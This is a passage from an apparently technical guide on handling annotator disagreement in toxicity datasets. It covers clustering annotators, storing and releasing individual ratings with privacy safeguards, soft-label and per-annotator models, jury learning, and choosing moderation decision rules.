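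A requester can test whether clusters of annotators represent points of view by hiding some of each annotator's ratings before clustering. If they do, a cluster's label should predict its members' hidden ratings better than either the overall majority label or the label of a random group of the same size. The random group is needed because any small group that includes a person's own past ratings can appear to match that person.

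*Voices in a Crowd* (2024) also clusters annotators by their behaviour alone, but it checks the clusters differently, by comparing them afterwards with what the researchers know about the people in them. Grouping by demographics from the start would put people who share an attribute together even when they disagree. Using demographics only after clustering allows smaller groups within a demographic category to appear. A cluster that matches no recorded attribute may still be real, since demographics explain only a small part of how people rate.

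### Groups or a continuous range

All these methods assume that annotators fall into groups. Annotators might instead vary by degree, with a few very strict, a few very lenient and most in between, and a clustering algorithm would still divide them. If their strictness follows a bell curve, splitting it down the middle puts two nearly identical people on either side of the line into different groups and treats each as a typical member. The two groups would still account for 64% of the variation in strictness, so a high percentage is not evidence that groups exist.

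*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) compares two explanations of how people's judgements differ, using ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. One is that people value the same qualities and differ only in how much each quality matters to them. The other is that some people prefer the opposite of what most people prefer. Higashi built a model for each explanation and checked which one better predicted the judgements of people left out of its training data.

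Differences in emphasis were enough for faces, but the model that allowed opposite preferences did better for artworks. The 553 people who rated the art differed mainly in how much they liked abstract compared with figurative work. About 28% of them leaned the opposite way from the average, but they were the tail of a continuous range rather than a separate group. When Higashi arranged everyone by preference, there was one peak and no gap. Simulated raters with a continuous range of tastes also reproduced the pattern in the data better than a simulated crowd in which a separate 10% had reversed preferences.

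The share of raters whose preferences ran against the group's also depended on who did the rating. It was only 3% among 129 students in Japan and China who judged some of the same artworks, compared with 10% in the original sample. Having an opposite preference in art also did not predict having one in fashion or landscapes. A cluster label such as "contrarian" would therefore not have transferred to another crowd or another kind of image.

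A single peak doesn't rule out groups, because two bell-shaped groups of equal size and spread merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Higashi also formed some of the hypotheses after seeing the first results, and none of the datasets concerned toxicity. Judgements of toxicity may split more sharply than judgements of a painting, because some people recognise a slur and others don't.

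Annotators' emotion labels show a similar mixture of gradual and specific differences. Öhman and colleagues compared how many labels each of 76 annotators of the Reddit emotion data chose with how many others chose for the same comments. Most were close to the average, but a long tail of annotators chose many more. Clustering annotators by agreement could therefore separate those who choose many labels from those who choose few, even if they understand the comments in the same way.

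The annotators also differed over particular pairs of emotions, such as anger and annoyance, even after the researchers accounted for how many labels each person used. An annotator could treat the emotions in one pair as nearly the same but distinguish those in another. A single set of annotator clusters for the whole dataset can't represent this, because the same two people would belong in one cluster for some comments and in different clusters for others.

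For toxicity, a requester can compare the two descriptions on a set of comments that everyone rates. One model assigns each annotator to a cluster, and the other places each annotator on a few continuous scales, such as strictness about swearing and strictness about insults to a group. Both then predict ratings that the requester has held back. The set needn't be large, because Higashi's models could place a new person after only 10 to 20 judgements, but it should include several comments of each kind that might divide people. If the continuous scales predict the held-back ratings as well as the clusters do, the requester has no reason to sort the annotators into groups.

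## Storing, releasing and using the separate ratings

A requester can lose much of the value of separate ratings by storing them badly. The safest format is a table with one row per rating, as in this invented example.

| Item | Annotator | Rating | Submitted | Batch | Task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C17 | A04 | Toxic | 2 March, 10:14:05 | 2 | 1 |
| C18 | A04 | Neither | 2 March, 10:14:19 | 2 | 1 |
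| C17 | A11 | Neither | 2 March, 15:40:52 | 2 | 1 |
| C17 | A04 | Toxic | 9 March, 09:03:31 | 7 | 1 |
| C17 | A29 | Neither | 16 March, 11:20:10 | 9 | 2 |

Recording the annotator, comment, time and question wording with each rating lets researchers check whether annotators are consistent and whether ratings are comparable. For example, annotator A04 rated comment C17 twice, a week apart, and gave the same answer. A29 rated it after the requester had reworded the question, so that rating may not be comparable with the others.

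| Missing column | What nobody can do without it |
|---|---|
| Item | Connect a rating to its comment |
| Annotator | See whether the same people always dissent, check consistency, or delete one person's ratings |
| Rating, as given | Return to the original scale after merging answers |
| Time | Find impossibly fast answers, or tell a first answer from a repeat |
| Batch | Keep each batch together when estimating the error of a result |
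| Task version | Separate a change in wording from a difference of opinion |

Skipped comments need their own code, because software may otherwise read a blank as "not toxic". The comment texts, the wording of each task version, the annotators' attributes and the removed ratings belong in separate files that use the same identifiers. Storing ten ratings for each of the 159,463 Wikipedia comments takes about 1.6 million short rows, which fit easily on a laptop.

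### Four levels of release

The requester then has to decide how much of this table to publish. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| Level | Example | What users still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | TensorFlow's copy of the Wikipedia data | Whether anyone disagreed |
| Label distribution | The Civil Comments scores | Whether the same people dissent each time |
| Anonymous annotator-level labels | The Gab hate speech data | Whether dissenters have anything in common |
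| Annotator-level labels with attributes | The sentiment data with annotators' race, gender and politics | The effect of anything the requester didn't ask about |

Anyone with data from the last level can calculate the other three, but nobody can recover the last level from the others. A requester who publishes only gold labels therefore chooses the aggregation rule for every later user. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that requesters publish annotator-level labels and leave that choice to users. They also recommend publishing annotators' attributes, but only where the requester can do so responsibly.

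### The risk of identifying annotators

Removing names doesn't make annotators anonymous. The 1,481 people in the sentiment data include one non-binary person, two people who gave their race as Middle Eastern and four Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders. Common attributes can also identify people in combination. Suppose a requester publishes each annotator's attributes using two genders, five age bands, six ethnic groups, three political positions and four levels of education, which allow 720 combinations. If each of 1,481 annotators were equally likely to have any of these combinations, about 13% would be the only person with theirs. A colleague who knew those five facts about one of these people, and knew that the person had taken part, could look up all of that person's ratings.

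Ratings can be sensitive because they may reveal what an annotator thinks about religion, race or sexuality. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) describe a method that works best when it has annotators' private attributes, such as sexual orientation. They acknowledge that attackers might recover these attributes by linking the data to other records, and suggest warning annotators of this risk before they start.

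Anonymous annotator-level labels carry less risk, provided the requester replaces the platform's worker identifiers with new random ones. Otherwise, anyone with two datasets from the same platform can match workers across them. Exact submission times can also help identify people, so the public file should give only the order of the ratings and the seconds spent on each.

Instead of publishing individual records of raters' attributes, a requester can publish each group's label distribution. The requester can leave out any group with only a few ratings of an item, since a distribution based on one person's ratings reveals that person's answer. Gordon and colleagues also point to *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to published figures so that one person's participation barely changes them. A common setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to a count. That shifts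 the toxic share by about 1.4 percentage points in a group of 100 raters, but by 28 points in a group of five. The published figures are therefore least accurate for the small groups whose views are hardest to find elsewhere. Protecting someone who rated many comments takes even more noise.

A reasonable default is to publish the anonymous annotator-level labels and share the annotators' attributes only with researchers who sign an agreement not to identify anyone. This slows outside research, and some researchers won't get access. But it lets the requester who collected the data decide later whether to publish the attributes, which can't be undone.

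Annotators may also want to withdraw their ratings. To delete the right rows, the requester needs to know which identifier belongs to whom, but keeping a list of those links is a privacy risk. One solution is to show annotators their random identifier at the end of the task, so that they can quote it in a withdrawal request and the requester can destroy the list. Withdrawn ratings will still remain in copies that other people have already downloaded.

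### What to document

A table of ratings doesn't show how the requester obtained them. *CrowdWorkSheets*, the documentation template by Díaz and colleagues, has questions about the task, the annotators, the platform, the analysis and the release. The answers to these questions are what matter most to someone interpreting disagreement.

| Topic | What to record |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | The platform, the intended and actual mix of annotators, and any perspectives the requester deliberately favoured or excluded |
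| Instructions | The exact text of every version, how the requester tested it, and any warnings about upsetting material |
| Filtering | The definition of quality, the rules for removal, and how many people from each group they removed |
| Pay | The amount per task, the median time it took, and the pay standard the requester followed |
| Release | How the published labels relate to the ratings, what annotators agreed to, and what could make the labels outdated |

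Díaz and colleagues fill in the template for an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets. The imaginary team recruits people who have experienced online harassment and makes sure that at least 10% are over 65. To exclude members of hateful communities, it also rejects anyone who doesn't mark as toxic several tweets that the team considers unambiguously toxic. These choices are defensible for studying harm to vulnerable users, but they probably raise the share of "toxic" ratings. Users who read the documentation would know not to treat a 60% toxic share as an estimate of public opinion, which they could easily do if they had only the ratings.

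A description of workers' pay needs more detail than an hourly rate. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which crowd workers spent 18 minutes on unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every paid hour. With that much unpaid work, a task that pays $15 an hour yields about $11.50 per hour of total working time.

Balayn and Bozzon recommend publishing the score and size of every group compared in an evaluation, because a poor score for a group of 30 people is much weaker evidence than the same score for a group of 1,800.

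### Training on label distributions

The simplest way to use separate ratings is to train a classifier on soft labels. The usual measure of error in training is *cross-entropy*,

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log q(y)$$

where p is the target distribution and q is the classifier's prediction. Suppose 30% of annotators call a comment toxic. With a majority label, the target is 0% toxic, and training pushes the prediction towards zero. With a soft label, the error is lowest when the classifier predicts exactly 30%. It is then 0.61 (using natural logarithms), compared with 1.39 for a prediction of 1%.

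A developer can also use every rating as a separate training example. This is nearly equivalent to training on the label distribution, because the average loss over a comment's ratings equals the cross-entropy against their distribution. The main difference is that using separate ratings gives more weight to comments with more ratings.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets. They trained small classifiers ten times with each kind of label and measured the KL divergence between the predictions and the annotators' distributions, where lower is better. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label.

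| Data | Ratings per item | KL: majority labels | KL: soft labels | Accuracy: majority labels | Accuracy: soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Soft labels improved the match with the annotators on all three datasets without significantly reducing accuracy, and they increased accuracy on the sentence pairs. The paper's summary gives an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the average calculated from its results table is about 20%. The reduction was 32% only for the photographs. It was 16% for politeness, the task closest to toxicity.

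A model that matches the annotators better on average may still be poor at recognising which items divide them. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.13 with majority labels to 0.28 with soft labels, which is still weak.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that soft labels brought predictions much closer to the distributions of human labels on items people disagreed about, but made little difference on most others. An overall average could hide this improvement in a test set of mostly harmless comments, so developers should report results for disputed and undisputed items separately.

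*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which soft labels and separate ratings outperformed more complex ways of training on disagreement. A developer who needs only label distributions should start with one of these two simpler methods.

### Predicting each annotator

A soft-label model predicts how many people will object to a comment, but not which people. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained models to predict each annotator's ratings separately. They used the Gab posts, which had 18 annotators, and BERT versions of the three designs that Belay and colleagues later applied to clusters. In every design, they trained each annotator's output only on the posts that person had rated. To get a single label, they took a majority vote of the 18 predictions.

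| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual ratings | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Shared, yes-or-no outputs | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Shared, separate output layers | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The model with separate output layers took about 9% longer to train than the model trained on majority labels, but it predicted the majority label better. One possible reason is that majority labels can be inconsistent. If different people rate two posts that contain the same phrase, one post can be labelled hate speech and the other not. An individual annotator is more likely to treat the phrase the same way in both posts.

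The advantage depends on having enough ratings from each person. On the Reddit emotion data, the same design beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 ratings in the training data, and some had never chosen the emotion in question. When the researchers kept only the 53 most active annotators, the design did better than the majority-label model on four of the six, although the ranges of scores largely overlapped. This restriction also removes the views of annotators who gave few ratings. Training on clusters of annotators, as Belay and colleagues did, is one way to keep those views.

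Separate predictions also help identify comments that a person should check. Davani and colleagues measured how much the 18 predictions for a post varied, on a scale from 0 to 0.25. The average was 0.05 when the majority prediction was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. For instance, the majority prediction wrongly cleared the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which every annotator had called hate speech. But eight of the 18 predictions flagged it, so a rule that sent split predictions to a moderator would have caught the error. The rule would have missed a small but significant number of errors where the predictions weren't split.

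A model that predicts individual ratings more accurately can be less accurate at predicting the aggregated label. Ren and colleagues added an annotator layer that improved the prediction of individual ratings. When they averaged the model's predictions for all 23 annotators to get one label per tweet, the result was substantially less accurate than the prediction of a BERT model trained on aggregated labels. They attribute this to the way the dataset was divided, since clusters of annotators had seen different tweets and the model had to guess how people would rate unfamiliar material. A simpler version of their model, which learned only which answers each person favoured, did about as well as BERT on the aggregated labels. A developer who needs both individual and aggregated predictions should test the model on each.

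One output layer per person is impractical for a crowd of thousands, most of whom rated only a few dozen items. The usual alternative is to give a single model the comment and a list of numbers representing the annotator. The model learns these numbers from the person's ratings and can combine them with attributes such as age. People who rate similarly end up with similar numbers, so the model can partly fill gaps in one person's record with ratings from others. *Beyond Consensus* describes this partial sharing as the most successful approach so far, but finds mixed evidence for adding demographics. A model with few ratings from a group may also predict a stereotype of that group.

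### Jury learning

*Jury learning* uses a model of this kind to let a moderator choose whose judgements count. Gordon and colleagues built it on the Stanford toxicity data, and it works in five steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate any comment.
2. Choose the jury's composition, such as six women and six men, or four seats for members of the group that a comment targets.
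3. Draw annotators at random who fit the seats, predict their ratings of the new comment and average them.
4. Repeat the draw 100 times and take the median jury's average as the verdict.
5. Report how often other juries of the same composition would have decided differently.

The researchers compared predictions with individual annotators' ratings of 5,000 new comments on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for every annotator, was off by 0.90 on average. A version of their model whose only information about annotators was their groups was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The full model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

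Knowing who the annotator was again helped the model much more than knowing which groups they belonged to. But most annotators had rated only about 20 comments, so the model may mainly have learned how strict each person was overall. It could then predict a lenient person's average rating well but fail to predict that they would object to a particular slur.

Gordon and colleagues asked content moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries of 12 people, and could analyse the juries of 16 moderators. Compared with the annotators behind a typical label in the dataset, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of annotators had disagreed more often about the comments with reversed decisions (46%) than about the others (37%). The researchers didn't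 compare these juries with one that matched the original crowd, so some of the reversals may come from the more accurate model rather than the juries' composition.

The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose one group's predicted ratings of a comment average 0.7, another's average 1.7, and the platform removes comments above 1. A jury with nine members of the first group and three of the second averages 0.95, so the comment stays. Moving one seat to the second group raises the average to 1.03, so the platform removes the comment. This shows a moderator that the verdict depends heavily on how the seats are divided between the groups.

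These jurors' ratings are predictions, and the people they are based on never saw the comment. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that models are worst at predicting people who often disagree with others. This is a particular problem because moderators use juries to hear from such people. A platform should therefore regularly ask real members of the group to rate a sample of comments and compare their answers with the predictions.

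### Testing against distributions and people

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends testing models against the distribution of human answers as well as majority labels. It lists cross-entropy, KL divergence and the correlation between human and model uncertainty as ways to compare a model with that distribution.

For ratings on a scale, these measures have a drawback, because they ignore how far apart the answers are. Suppose everyone rates a comment 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Model A predicts that 70% will answer 0 and 30% will answer 1, while model B predicts 70% for 0 and 30% for 4. Both have the same KL divergence, although B's mistake is much worse. *Earth Mover's Distance* takes the order into account:

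$$EMD(p, q) = \sum_{k} |F_p(k) - F_q(k)|$$

Here F(k) is the share of ratings at or below k. The distance is 0.3 for model A and 1.2 for model B. It measures how far ratings must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, so shifting 30% of the ratings by four steps gives a distance four times as large as shifting them by one.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, used this distance and several other measures to train models that predict label distributions from text alone. They then tested how well the models identified the comments with the most varied ratings. The best correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.45 for hate speech, 0.39 for offensive language and 0.31 for the Stanford toxicity data. These correlations are low partly because the test is noisy, since the toxicity comments had about five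 ratings each and the hate speech comments about 11.

They also examined comments that split people into opposite camps, using an index of opposition:

$$2 \times \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The three terms are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. If 40% of ratings are low, 40% high and 20% in the middle, the index is 0.64. If all are in the middle, it is 0. The models' predictions were least accurate for the most polarised comments and often underestimated how opposed the ratings were. A platform that uses predicted disagreement to choose comments for human review will therefore miss many that most need it.

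A model can match the overall distribution of ratings and still predict some people's ratings poorly, so a test should also compare its predictions with each annotator's own ratings and average the scores by group. The result depends on how the tester forms the groups. Balayn and Bozzon showed this on the Wikipedia data with two simple classifiers, one trained on majority labels and the other on workers' separate ratings together with their age, gender and education. The table gives the average performance across groups and the standard deviation between groups, which is low when a model performs about equally well for all groups.

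| Grouping | Measure | Majority labels | Separate ratings and attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender and education | Average | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| | Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| How often workers disagreed with the majority | Average | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| | Standard deviation | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The majority-label model's errors were spread more evenly across demographic groups. The other model predicted well for groups with plenty of training data and badly for the rest.

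Grouping workers by how often they disagreed with the majority reversed the ranking of the two models. The majority-label model did worst for the workers who disagreed most, and the second model narrowed that gap but did not close it. The second difference is small, and some of the demographic groups had too few workers for a reliable score. Still, the demographic comparison alone would have favoured the model that was worse for workers who often disagreed. A model can also score evenly across groups because it does badly for all of them, so the average score needs to appear beside the measure of evenness.

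### When somebody has to decide

A platform that keeps separate ratings for a comment must still eventually leave the comment up or take it down, so the separate ratings may seem pointless. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* makes the related criticism that tests using label distributions measure whether a model matches human opinion, not whether it leads to good decisions.

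To decide what to do with a comment, a platform needs a rule as well as ratings, and keeping the ratings separate lets it choose that rule openly. Suppose 30% of a platform's users find a comment toxic, including 70% of the group it targets. If that group makes up 10% of users, about 26% of the other users find the comment toxic. Three possible rules give these results.

| Rule: remove the comment if | Share who find it toxic | Result |
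|---|---|---|
| More than half of all users find it toxic | 30% | Stays up |
| More than half of the targeted group find it toxic | 70% | Comes down |
| More than half of a mixed jury, six from the group and six others, find it toxic | 48% | Stays up |

With seven seats for the targeted group, the jury's share would be 52% and the comment would come down.

The first rule lets a large majority decide how much abuse a small group must put up with. The second protects that group, but it could also let members of a church or political party suppress criticism of it. It also requires someone to determine whom each comment targets. The jury is a compromise, and its result depends on how many seats the platform gives each side.

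The threshold of one half is also a choice. Suppose the platform believes that leaving a comment up harms a reader who objects to it three times as much as removing it harms a reader who doesn't. If p is the share of readers who object, removing the comment does less harm than leaving it up when 3p is greater than 1 - p, so when p is above 25%. At that threshold, even the rule that counts all users equally would remove the comment.

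The rules a user can apply depend on how the requester released the data. A gold label of "not toxic" is already the result of the first rule, and nobody can undo it. With a label distribution, users can choose a different threshold, but a rule about the targeted group requires group-level distributions or annotators' attributes. Such a rule also requires enough annotators from the group. With 25 of them, the 70% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With five, the error is about 20 points, and the true share could easily be below half.

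Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for unpopular decisions. They argue that the platform remains responsible and should publish the jury's composition. It should also publish the threshold, and settle both before it sees the results for particular comments. When it removes a comment, it can then tell the commenter whose ratings it counted, how many of those raters objected and what share the rule required, and the commenter can challenge any of the three.
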